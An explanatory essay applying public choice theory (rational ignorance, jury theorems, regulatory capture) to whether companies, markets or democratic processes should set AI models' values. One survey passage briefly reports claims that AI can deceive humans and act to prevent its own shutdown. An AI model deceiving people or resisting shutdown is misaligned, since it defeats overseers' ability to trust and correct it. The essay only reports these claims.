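# Public choice critiques of democratic processes for setting AI values

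## What are an AI's values, and who can set them?

An AI model's values are its standing dispositions: what it refuses to do, how it treats contested questions, and whose interests it weighs when they conflict. A few companies now decide most of this for chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that the public should decide instead, through laws, votes or deliberation. Public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies voters, officials and lobbyists as people who respond to incentives, gives reasons to doubt that this would go well. Its practitioners ask how a political process would work with ordinary people running it, and whether the results would be better than those of a market in which customers pick the model they like.

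Judging that dispute requires knowing where a model's values come from. A language model begins as a program that predicts text, and at that stage it will continue whatever it is given, whether a manifesto or a recipe. The company that owns it then writes a description of the behaviour it wants and trains the model towards it. After release, businesses that build products on the model and people who use those products can change its behaviour further.

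### One request, several decisions

Suppose a resident of a growing city asks a chatbot for a persuasive essay arguing that the city should ban buildings taller than three storeys. Most of her neighbours think the idea is foolish.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The October edition (OpenAI, 2025) includes almost exactly this request as a worked example, with a three-storey limit. Under the spec, the model should write the essay, and OpenAI marks as a violation an answer that declines because low buildings might prevent sustainable growth and make people rely on cars. Its competitor Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, reaches nearly the same result by different reasoning. *Claude’s Constitution* classes a commissioned essay as a "performative assertion", a statement that both parties know is not the speaker's own view,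 so writing it breaches no rule of honesty. Claude may add a caveat that the essay does not express its own view.

Somebody had to choose even this small caveat, and somebody had to choose what the model should do if the resident asks for its own opinion. Both companies want their models to withhold opinions on contested political questions by default, but OpenAI makes exceptions. If asked whether slavery should be legal, for example, its model should plainly say that slavery is wrong. A more intelligent model would not remove the need for such choices. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone cannot settle trade-offs between values, because people disagree about what "helpful and safe" means in a given case.

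Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. One person, Amanda Askell, wrote most of Anthropic's constitution. Both companies openly state interests of their own, so showing that they have them doesn't require economic theory. OpenAI lists protecting its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm as a goal, and Anthropic says Claude should take into account reputational, legal, political and financial harm to the company.

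A written statement of values affects a model only through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people grade or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their grades, and the company adjusts the first model to give answers that would score well. The graders work from instructions. OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the company's current spec, was meant to guide the researchers and data labellers who produce this training data. Graders who find a height limit absurd may still grade a forceful essay lower than a hedged one, and the model can then learn to hedge even though no one wrote a rule telling it to.

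Anthropic supplements human ratings with Constitutional AI, a method in which the model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training (Fortune, 2026). The company's 2023 list of principles drew on both the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, which suggests that it had considerable discretion over what to include.

Training also instils the chosen values imperfectly. OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully match the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a revision or teach the wrong thing by accident, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers later. For example, a model trained mostly on essays for popular causes might refuse the resident's request. This gap between text and behaviour exists whoever chooses the values, so a parliament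 that required frank essays would face it just as a company does.

The business that builds a product on the model, which OpenAI calls a developer and Anthropic an operator, also has some control over the model's values. OpenAI ranks instructions from most to least authority: "root" rules that nobody can override in a conversation, OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. The rule about arguing for any point on the spectrum of opinion is at the user level, so a developer can turn it off. A property firm could instruct its chatbot to argue only for taller buildings, and the chatbot would then not write the resident's essay.

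Users may not know why a model answers as it does. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the model complies, and OpenAI notes that the user may be unaware of the change. OpenAI gives developers this latitude because it expects those who restrict users too heavily to be "less competitive in an open market". How well this protects users depends largely on whether that economic forecast is true. Anthropic likewise lets operators adjust Claude within Anthropic's bounds, and users adjust it within the operators' bounds, but Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere. Without a rule like this, users may not find out that they have a reason to leave.

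The resident is the last to adjust the model's behaviour. She can ask for a fiercer tone or for no caveat, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a settings menu where ChatGPT's users can choose a base style and adjust its warmth. If nobody changes anything, the default behaviour applies. The same notes record two revisions of the Model Spec since October 2025, one in December 2025 and one in August 2026. OpenAI's announcements of these revisions mention guidance on teenagers and false premises, among other things, but don't mention any change to the rules on political argument.

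### Two families of process

Ratings and constitutions put values into a model, but they don't determine whose values go in. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) insist on this distinction in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, and they think other writers on the subject often miss it. Experts could draft a constitution or decide what the raters' data should be, but so could everyone the model affects. Politics and the market can therefore influence value-setting, meaning any process that decides a model's dispositions, at each of the stages above.

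Politics can shape an AI's values through several channels. A legislature can pass a statute, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which prohibits certain systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. An agency can write detailed rules under a statute or issue a code, such as the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily. Governments can also attach conditions to what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to procure only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Public-input exercises can also inform a company's own rules, as one did when OpenAI revised its Model Spec in September 2025, though OpenAI made the final decisions. Any of these channels could affect the resident's essay. A statute might forbid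 chatbots to write campaign material before a local vote, or a purchasing rule might require them to present the opposing case with every argument.

In the market, people influence an AI's values by buying a product or declining to, switching to a competitor, or customising what they have. Companies also guess what will sell and adjust their products in advance. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, one of its ChatGPT models, in March 2026, it reported fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends and credited user feedback. A person who dislikes disclaimers might get fewer of them without voting, switching or complaining, because enough other people complained. Market and political influence overlap, since companies try to anticipate legislators as well as customers, and a legislature may choose only to make switching easier.

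Frazier (2026) suggests that documents like Anthropic's constitution may give laboratories, users and the public a new way to shape AI tools. He is probably right that a published text gives everyone something specific to argue over, but publication does not settle whose view should prevail when they disagree.

### Should buyers decide?

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that buyers' choices should decide what is produced, and so which values AI products have. The liberal case for it rests on buyers' freedom to go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum do not use the term, and they end by favouring a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, but they state the core of the argument well. If an AI assistant refuses on ethical grounds to order meat, its user is not coerced as long as she can easily switch to another assistant or buy the meat herself, just as a supermarket that stocks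 only vegan food does not coerce its shoppers. The refusal becomes coercive once that assistant is the standard way to shop and avoiding it is a heavy burden. On this view, a supply of differently aligned models can protect people from imposed values without a vote. A liberal would add that a market can serve the resident and her neighbours at once, whereas a vote on her essay produces one rule for the whole city.

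Huang, Papyshev and Wong, in a 2025 paper that Steingrüber and Baum quote, make the case for democracy by warning that without a broad and inclusive process for choosing values, AI systems can come to serve particular groups disproportionately and deepen existing inequalities. Purchases reflect the wishes of buyers, and those who spend more count for more. If a chatbot argues for a height limit, the neighbours who would have to live under that limit have no say in the chatbot's sale. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that unless someone works out how public regulation of AI would operate in practice, private corporate bodies will most likely govern it, like the board, nicknamed a "Supreme Court", that Facebook set up. The essay grants that democracies' responses are often confused and late, and that when they succeed they do so by "muddling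 through".

The liberal argument weakens if switching models is expensive or if the available models all share the same values. The democratic argument weakens if the groups it aims to restrain end up steering the process. Steingrüber and Baum add that people who disagree deeply may agree only on a set of rules too minimal to govern a model, in which case whoever fills in the rest is imposing values again. AI systems can also shape the preferences that a democratic process tries to discover, according to the Knight Institute essay. Customers' tastes seem no better protected from this influence, so purchases seem to have the same problem as votes.

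### The same people in both places

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, is one of the founding texts of public choice and offers a way to compare the two kinds of process. Buchanan and Tullock argued that an analyst should assume the same motives in markets and politics, because people do not change character when they vote or work in a ministry. Many economists of the time instead explained markets by the self-interest of buyers and sellers, but assumed that a government would pursue the public good when it stepped in to fix a market that worked badly. If motives are the same in both settings, any difference in results must come from the rules and incentives.

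Shoppers and voters face different incentives because a shopper gets what she picks, while a voter gets whatever the majority picks, as Buchanan stressed in a 1954 article on voting and the market. From this contrast, public choice theorists predict that voters will learn little about matters that one vote cannot settle. They also predict that small groups with a lot at stake will organise better than a large public with little at stake per person, and that officials will attend to whoever can help or harm their careers.

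Public choice critiques do not imply that markets are always better than collective decisions, and Buchanan and Tullock did not claim that they do. Their central method compares the costs of requiring different numbers of people, K, in a group of N to agree before the group acts. Each member expects to bear a cost, E(K), from decisions that others force on her. This cost falls as K rises and reaches zero when K = N, because she can then veto anything that harms her. Each member also bears a share of the cost of reaching agreement, D(K), which rises with K. The best rule is the K that minimises E(K) + D(K), which need not be a simple majority. The group should decide collectively only if that minimum is lower than the cost its members impose on one another when each acts alone. When users ask an AI for an essay about building heights, the cost they impose on others looks small, so the calculation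 favours leaving the matter to the user. For bomb-making instructions that cost is enormous, so even a fairly clumsy collective rule may be worth having.

The assumption of equal motives leaves much open, including what the motives are. Buchanan and Tullock allowed that people may care about others. The narrower claim that voters pursue their own material interest fits the evidence poorly. One vote almost never decides a national election, so a purely self-interested citizen would usually stay at home, but millions vote. In a 1981 study of American voters, Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found that people's views of the national economy predicted their votes better than their personal finances did.

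In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky revised the assumption that voters act out of self-interest. They argued that people have the same motives when they vote and when they shop, but a voter can use her ballot to express what she approves of because it will almost certainly change nothing, while a shopper has to pay for her choice and live with it. On this account, the same person might buy a chatbot that writes whatever she asks and also vote for a law that makes chatbots add warnings. Public choice theory can explain the discrepancy, but it cannot determine which choice better represents her values. The self-interest assumption is safer for lobbyists and firms, who get paid for results.

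The public choice critique applies to AI companies as well. The people who write model specifications have to think about employers, investors and competitors, much as legislators have to think about donors and elections. Anyone who compares either group with an idealised version of the other commits what economists call the nirvana fallacy, which is rejecting a real institution because it falls short of a perfect one. A comparison should be between real processes, and should specify what each does better and for whom. A process might correct mistakes quickly but do nothing for a person who wants an essay defending an unpopular view, and its benefits might go to paying customers or to people who never use the product.

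## Do voters have reason to learn how AI models behave?

A voter who dislikes how chatbots handle political questions can support a candidate who promises a law about it. To choose well, she would have to know what the models do now and what they would do under the proposed law, but public choice theorists doubt that she has reason to find out.

Their argument goes back to *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) by the economist Anthony Downs. Downs assumed that people gather information for as long as the next piece is worth more than the time it takes to get. Political information is valuable to a voter if it leads her to back the better party instead of the worse one. But unless her vote decides the election, the same party takes office whichever way she votes. She should therefore learn only if p × S > C, where p is the chance that her vote is decisive, S is what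 she stands to gain from the better result, and C is the value of the time learning takes. In a large electorate p is tiny, and Downs concluded that C exceeds p × S even when learning takes trivial effort. Staying uninformed for this reason is called rational ignorance. Everyone would benefit from a well-informed electorate, but each person gets that benefit whether or not she informs herself, so each leaves the reading to others.

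Downs recognized that voters pick up some facts for free, from friends or from the car radio, and he left these out of the calculation. He also listed four reasons why a rational person might learn more. She may enjoy politics, expect a very close election, want to sway other people's votes, or want to influence policy directly as a lobbyist. The last reason applies to employees of any company that an AI law would affect, who have good reason to read a bill that most voters will never read.

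### What one vote is worth

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated p, the chance that one vote decides the election, for US presidential elections in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for an electoral college victory by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. Using polls from a week before the 2008 election, they put the average American's chance at 1 in 60 million. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, it was about 1 in 10 million.

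Suppose a voter needs an hour to learn how models behave and what each candidate would do about it, and she values that hour at $30. If her vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, the hour is worthwhile only if she personally stands to gain more than $1.8 billion from the better candidate. If she stands to gain $10,000, the expected return on her hour is about a sixtieth of a cent. In the four closest states, she would need to gain more than $300 million. Gelman (2016) estimated a higher chance for voters in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in that year's election, 1 in 2 million, which still requires a stake of $60 million.

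Most voters are not that selfish, judging by evidence that Americans vote more on the national economy than on their own finances. If a voter cares about other people as much as herself, and the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans, the total stake is $33 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of securing it is worth $550. For her, a large electorate does not make the effort pointless, because the number of people who benefit grows as the chance of being decisive shrinks. *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) describes a short proof of this by the philosopher Toby Ord. If the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak and the election is not a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than 1 in the number of voters. The proof covers single-level elections, so it does not apply directly to the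 electoral college.

This is the best reply to Downs, but it gives voters a stronger reason to vote than to study. A correct vote is worth $550, and an hour of reading only improves the odds of casting one. To be worth $30, the hour must make the voter about five and a half percentage points more likely to choose the right candidate. That seems achievable. However, the $100 per person covers everything the candidates disagree about, including taxes and wars. If their disagreement over AI values is worth $10 per person, the hour must make her about 55 points more likely to get that question right, which an hour of reading will rarely do. Somin (2006) similarly argues in *Knowledge about Ignorance* that voting is often a sensible choice for a citizen even when studying the issues closely is not. He also argues that rational ignorance leads voters to make poor use of the information they do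 have.

### The buyer does a little better

Buchanan stressed that a buyer, unlike a voter, gets what he picks. In his article on the subject, translated into French as *Vote et marché* (1954), he deliberately assumed that people know equally much in both settings, so the argument from ignorance is Downs's, not his. He expected voters to weigh costs less carefully than buyers do because many people share responsibility for a vote. He did see an advantage in voting, because people who choose for a whole group may think more about the general interest.

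The buyer's p in Downs's formula is therefore 1, but that alone does not make him well informed. A man who pays $240 a year for a chatbot could find one that suits him 10% better by spending an hour on tests. He would gain $24 for $30 worth of time, so he stays ignorant too. But he falls only $6 short, while the selfish voter falls short by nearly the whole $30, so small changes would make testing worthwhile for the buyer. It would be worthwhile if it took 45 minutes, or if he spent the hour on behalf of a firm with 500 subscriptions, which would gain $12,000. The subscription price may also understate what is at stake, since a person can rely on a cheap chatbot for a decision that involves much more money.

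Buyers do seem to save effort by not always checking AI advice. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 US adults in May 2026, 58%, apparently of daily users, said they had acted on AI advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

Munger, in *Citizen or Consumer?*, adds that badly informed consumers harm only themselves, whereas badly informed voters harm everyone else. He seems right about voters, but his claim about consumers is too strong for AI, because people use chatbots to write to, advise and argue with others. A landlord who never notices that his chatbot gives bad legal advice may harm his tenants by following it. Still, when users bear most of the harm from their own ignorance, they might at least learn from it.

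### What an hour of testing would miss

According to the blog Cafe Hayek (2020), the economist Herbert Stein once mocked the belief that ordinary people can wisely choose their officials but cannot choose a refrigerator. A chatbot is harder to judge than a refrigerator, because people notice when their food spoils. Suppose a model gives slanted political advice in 1 conversation out of 1,000. A user who tries 50 test prompts has about a 5% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). For a 95% chance, she would need about 3,000 prompts, which would take 50 hours at one a minute, or $1,500 of her time at $30 an hour. She would also have to recognise the slant. The company is much better placed to detect the fault, since it would occur about 100,000 times in 100 million conversations.

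A voter's knowledge of AI models also goes out of date, since companies keep revising their specifications and their models. A buyer can test a model again after an update, but a voter choosing a president for four years is judging how the candidates would handle models that nobody has built yet.

Companies also generally don't disclose which examples they trained a model on or how their graders applied their instructions. If a chatbot refuses to write a resident's essay against tall buildings, she cannot tell whether the company intended the refusal, produced it by accident, or let another business switch it on. A buyer can leave a model he dislikes without knowing why it behaves as it does, but someone who wants to correct the behaviour by law needs to know the cause, because a rule about written specifications would not fix a refusal that training produced by accident.

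### What the public knows about AI

Surveys give some idea of how much Americans have learned about AI anyway, though many measure awareness rather than understanding. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half said they had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. Surveys that test understanding with factual questions give a less flattering picture.

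A team led by Rutgers University researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults online in July and August 2026, using quotas and weights instead of a random sample. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, respondents scored 48% on average. Random guessing would average 50%, although if respondents could answer "don't know", 48% would be a better score than that comparison suggests. Daily users were far more confident, with 82% saying they understood the basics, but they averaged only 49%.

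*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, weighted to represent the country. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Asked what a chatbot does when it responds to a prompt, 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next, 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said that a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly. About half of respondents understood that AI systems can make things up, and non-users were slightly more likely than users to know this. These results weaken the case that customers learn about a product simply by using it.

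A person can have sensible views on what a chatbot should refuse without knowing how it picks words. Knowing that "LLM" stands for "large language model", as 34% of the 1,000 Americans polled by YouGov (2026) did, is even less necessary. The belief that a chatbot retrieves fixed answers from a database matters more for value-setting, because someone who holds it may suppose that a law could correct the chatbot's politics by correcting the entries.

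The survey closest to the subject is the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for which pollsters asked 2,000 US adults which of 16 things AI can already do. They rated the knowledge of 24% as high (12 or more correct answers), 61% as moderate and 15% as low (seven or fewer). Just under half knew that AI can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its answer key is debatable. For example, respondents were marked correct for saying that AI cannot feel genuine emotions.

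The same surveys also asked for opinions, which respondents gave more readily. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. A person could sincerely hold views on both questions without ever having considered whether a chatbot should write a one-sided essay.

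### Do the errors cancel out?

Ignorance would do little damage if voters' mistakes were random. Suppose 90% of voters know nothing and split evenly between two options, while the other 10% know which is better and vote for it. The better option wins by 55% to 45%, and it would also have won if only the informed 10% had voted.

The classic statement of this idea is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. It assumes that a group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is greater than one half, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. At p = 0.51, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98% of the time. If p is less than one half, the chance falls toward zero as the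 group grows, and at p = 0.49 the larger group is right only about 2% of the time. A version of the theorem can hold even when becoming informed takes effort, provided that learning the first little bit takes almost none, because a very large number of voters who each know very little can still know a lot collectively.

The economist Bryan Caplan denied that voters meet these conditions. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he compared the economic beliefs of the American public with those of professional economists, adjusting for differences such as income and ideology. The public's errors tended to run in the same direction. For instance, people underestimated the benefits of markets and foreign trade, and were too pessimistic about the economy. Caplan's explanation goes further than Downs's. Since a mistaken vote does the voter herself almost no harm, she can believe whatever she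 finds agreeable, and many people find the same things agreeable. Caplan treats economists' beliefs as the standard of truth, and critics have asked whether economists have biases of their own.

Mishra's figures allow a rough test of whether people's errors about AI are random. The 72% who got the question about responses wrong had three wrong answers to choose from. If their errors had been random, each wrong answer would have drawn about 24%, and the correct answer would have come first with 28%. Instead, the database answer came first by a wide margin. On another question, about how AI learns to write, the correct answer did come first, with 39% saying that it reads huge amounts of text and 33% that programmers wrote down rules. Errors about AI are therefore systematic on some questions and not on others, and a legislator can't use the theorem to tell which questions are which.

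It is less clear whether such errors push policy in the direction Caplan predicts. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the low scorers' first choice to decide how advanced AI develops was the companies building it, while the high scorers preferred international scientific organisations. Caplan would have expected the uninformed to be the ones who distrust business. The comparison is weak evidence, because the low group has only about 300 people and the high scorers were also older and better educated. Still, it suggests that anyone who expects public ignorance to produce too much regulation of AI should check whether uninformed people actually favour more regulation. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were even more open to unrestricted development (46%) than the low scorers (39%).

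Condorcet's theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, and some disputes about AI values have none that everyone would accept. A large electorate might do well at judging whether a warning label changes what readers believe, which is a question of fact, but whether a chatbot should volunteer its opinion on abortion is mostly not a factual question.

### Borrowed knowledge

Voters can also save effort by copying people they trust. Downs argued that party ideologies save effort in a similar way, since a voter who knows what a party stands for can skip its positions on individual issues. This is reasonable only while the ideology predicts what the party does, but parties have some incentive to stay predictable because voters desert unreliable ones. The political scientist Arthur Lupia found support for such shortcuts in a 1994 study of five California ballot measures on insurance.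 Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which one the insurance industry backed voted much like those who had studied the details.

The cues on AI look less dependable. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they were confident in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident, while overall confidence had barely changed. Both parties' supporters had access to the same chatbots, so changes in the models cannot easily explain why their opinions moved in opposite directions. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and people probably took their cue from that. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar shift in confidence that the government can regulate AI, but that shift is easier to justify because the government had changed.

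Donald Wittman, an economist who thinks his colleagues are too hard on democracy, argued in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995) that voters need not study policy, because competing politicians have a strong incentive to expose bad policies and voters can discount claims from people with an obvious interest. If a law made chatbots useless for campaign writing, an opposition candidate could show voters the refusals. The argument works well for failures that are easy to demonstrate, but less well for a slant that appears in 1 conversation out of 1,000. A candidate may also find it easier to promise corrections to the database that voters imagine than to explain that it doesn't exist. Wittman's reasoning also applies to markets, where a company can advertise the faults of a rival's model.

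Chatbots themselves may make learning easier. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 13% of US adults got news from chatbots and about three in ten said that chatbots help keep them informed. In randomised trials with nearly 3,000 participants in the UK, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI model improved people's political knowledge. This is encouraging, but the improvement was about the same as from searching the internet, which voters could already do.

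Other studies are less conclusive. Participants who tried a voting-advice chatbot in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7, but the study did not test whether they did. Reported gains were larger among participants who liked AI and used chatbots often, which could mean that enthusiasm inflated the ratings. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) used a better measure. It questioned people in the United States and India about a political issue before and after a conversation with a chatbot, and recorded changes in knowledge separately from changes in confidence. Any study of this kind should separate them, given the gap between knowledge and confidence in the Rutgers survey.

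Suppose a chatbot cuts the learning time from an hour to five minutes, worth $2.50. The decision is now easy for the man with the $240 subscription, who gains $24. The voter who cares about her fellow citizens also has a much stronger reason to learn. A purely selfish voter still needs a personal stake of $150 million to make learning worthwhile.

A voter who asks a chatbot about a bill to regulate chatbots gets an easy answer, but the chatbot's maker has an interest in that answer, and the AI values in dispute may shape it. If millions of voters ask the same model, they will also share its mistakes, so they will not be judging independently, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires. A voter could compare answers from several companies' models, which would take perhaps ten more minutes.

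## Do AI companies capture the bodies that regulate them?

Public choice theorists expect AI companies to shape the bills that would govern them, because the companies' employees and lobbyists will read those bills even if most voters don't. They call it regulatory capture when a regulated industry's influence produces a policy that goes against the public interest. A captured process for setting AI values might only give legal force to values the companies had already chosen, which would make it a poor alternative to leaving the choice with them.

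### What an industry can get from the state

The economist George Stigler set out the classic argument about regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as a product that industries want and politicians supply. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper.

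Stigler started from the state's power to compel, which no private company has. An industry can use this power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or stop its members undercutting one another's prices. He thought an established industry would usually prefer keeping newcomers out to receiving a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had admitted no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

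Politicians need votes and money. An industry can offer campaign contributions, or jobs for officials who leave office. Its many customers could in principle offer more, but they would have to notice the issue and organise. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this point to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a compact group of producers organises more easily than a scattered public. Suppose a rule lets five AI companies charge each of 100 million subscribers an extra $5 a year. Each subscriber loses ten minutes' pay at $30 an hour, while each company gains $100 million, enough to fund a large lobbying office. Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit.

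Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. He found that limits tended to be higher where more farms had trucks, and where railways carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete. These results support the idea that organised interests shape rules, but they don't show that the regulated industry always wins, since the railways, the most heavily regulated industry involved, lost in many states.

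### Why the industry does not get everything

Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, gave the public more weight. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* explains that regulators in his model try to maximise political support, which can come from producers or consumers, as votes or campaign funding.

Suppose a regulator sets the price p of a product, and the industry's profit at that price is π. Her support, M(p, π), falls as p rises, because customers resent paying more, and it rises with π, because a richer industry is more grateful. She does best where the support she would lose from customers by raising the price slightly equals the support she would gain from the industry:

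−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

An industry free to choose would set the monopoly price, which maximizes its profit. Because profit is flat at its maximum, a small price cut from there costs the industry almost nothing but still pleases customers, so the regulator always sets a lower price. For example, suppose the industry earns 20p − p² million dollars when it charges p dollars above cost. The industry would choose p = 10 and earn $100 million. If the regulator's support equals profit minus 4p, she chooses p = 8, and the industry earns $96 million. If a scandal doubles the weight she puts on customers, changing her support to profit minus 8p, she chooses p = 6, and the industry earns $84 million.

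In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, Peltzman (1976) concluded that the costs of using politics limit both the size of the dominant group and its gains. He also expected every identifiable group to contain winners and losers. A rule on AI could therefore help large developers and hurt small ones in the same industry.

Regulators of AI values would rarely set prices, but they could make similar trades. A legislature might please voters by requiring a warning on every political essay a chatbot writes, and please companies by protecting them from lawsuits over essays that carry the warning. Peltzman's model also suggests that the public will have more influence over rules that voters notice. Voters would notice a law about how chatbots talk to children, but few would notice a technical annex on how companies must instruct the people who grade a model's answers, even though the annex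 might affect the model's values more.

### Too strict or too weak

People who accuse AI companies of capture often mean that the companies want strict rules to keep competitors out. Rules can have this effect even if they also do some good. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises two examples from Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford far more easily than small ones to prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

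An AI law can help large developers by imposing a fixed cost. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million spends 50%. The large developer may dislike the law but still benefit from having one less competitor.

But an industry can also gain from weak or absent rules. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this "corrosive capture", because the industry wears away a protection instead of building a barrier to competitors. Both forms can occur in one law. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes how a wealthy property developer funded a ballot initiative on privacy in California, and how legislators, afraid that voters would approve it, rushed to pass the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. They relied partly on language from lobbyists, which softened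 the requirements, but the law still imposed compliance costs that large firms could absorb more easily than small ones. On this account, big technology companies got both a weaker law than voters would have chosen and an advantage over smaller competitors.

In 2020, however, voters strengthened the act by approving a second initiative from the same developer. Peltzman's regulator would have expected this, because consumers who can bypass a legislature have some bargaining power.

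### How to tell

Capture theory can explain strict rules, weak rules and no rules at all, so it risks being impossible to disprove. A company's support for a bill can be read as an attempt to keep out competitors, and its opposition as an attempt to escape oversight. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture must first say what the public interest requires, in enough detail that others could dispute it. They must then show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

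The last requirement matters because a company and the public sometimes want the same thing. If regulators require developers to test models for help with biological weapons, and large developers approve, their approval may only mean that the tests are sensible. Carpenter likewise argues that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation worse but still better than nothing. Most arguments for leaving AI values to the market depend on capture being strong. If a captured regulator prevents half the harm an honest one would, at an acceptable cost, abolishing it would be a mistake. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) similarly warns against inferring from Stigler that regulation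 is always worse than the problem it addresses.

California's privacy act shows how hard the test is to pass. Dickinson has good evidence that industry acted, and the law can be compared with the ballot initiative it moved away from. It is less clear whether the initiative was closer to the public interest. Dickinson doubts that lawmakers know enough to say whether the benefits of privacy rules exceed their costs. If he is right, he cannot be confident that weakening the act harmed the public.

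### What the AI studies measured

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 expert interviews held in January and February 2024 about how industry was influencing US policy on general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worked at universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and they included one serving and one former congressional staffer. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers consider at all. They named advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of the information that reaches officials in 9.

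Most of the interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, rather than to rules so strict that they shut out competitors. Some cited attempts to loosen the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing power threshold at which a model counts as advanced. An open-source exemption can also make it easier for small developers to compete, so such proposals are hard to classify as simply good or bad.

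Most interviewees did not think US policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues caution against claiming that it was. The interviews are more than two years old, so they record what informed people expected early in the debate. The sample was small and partly a convenience sample, and the interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, so the table may have prompted some answers. The interviewees' disagreement about goals may be the more lasting finding. They proposed 14 different aims for AI regulation, and only one of them, preventing harm, came up in more than 7 interviews. People who disagree about what the public interest is will also disagree about what counts as capture.

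*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with an angrier tone. Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them by hand in 100 news articles, 75 from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and knowledge, and what they call "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of laws in areas such as copyright, privacy and labour. The argument that most often accompanied these mechanisms was that regulation stifles innovation.

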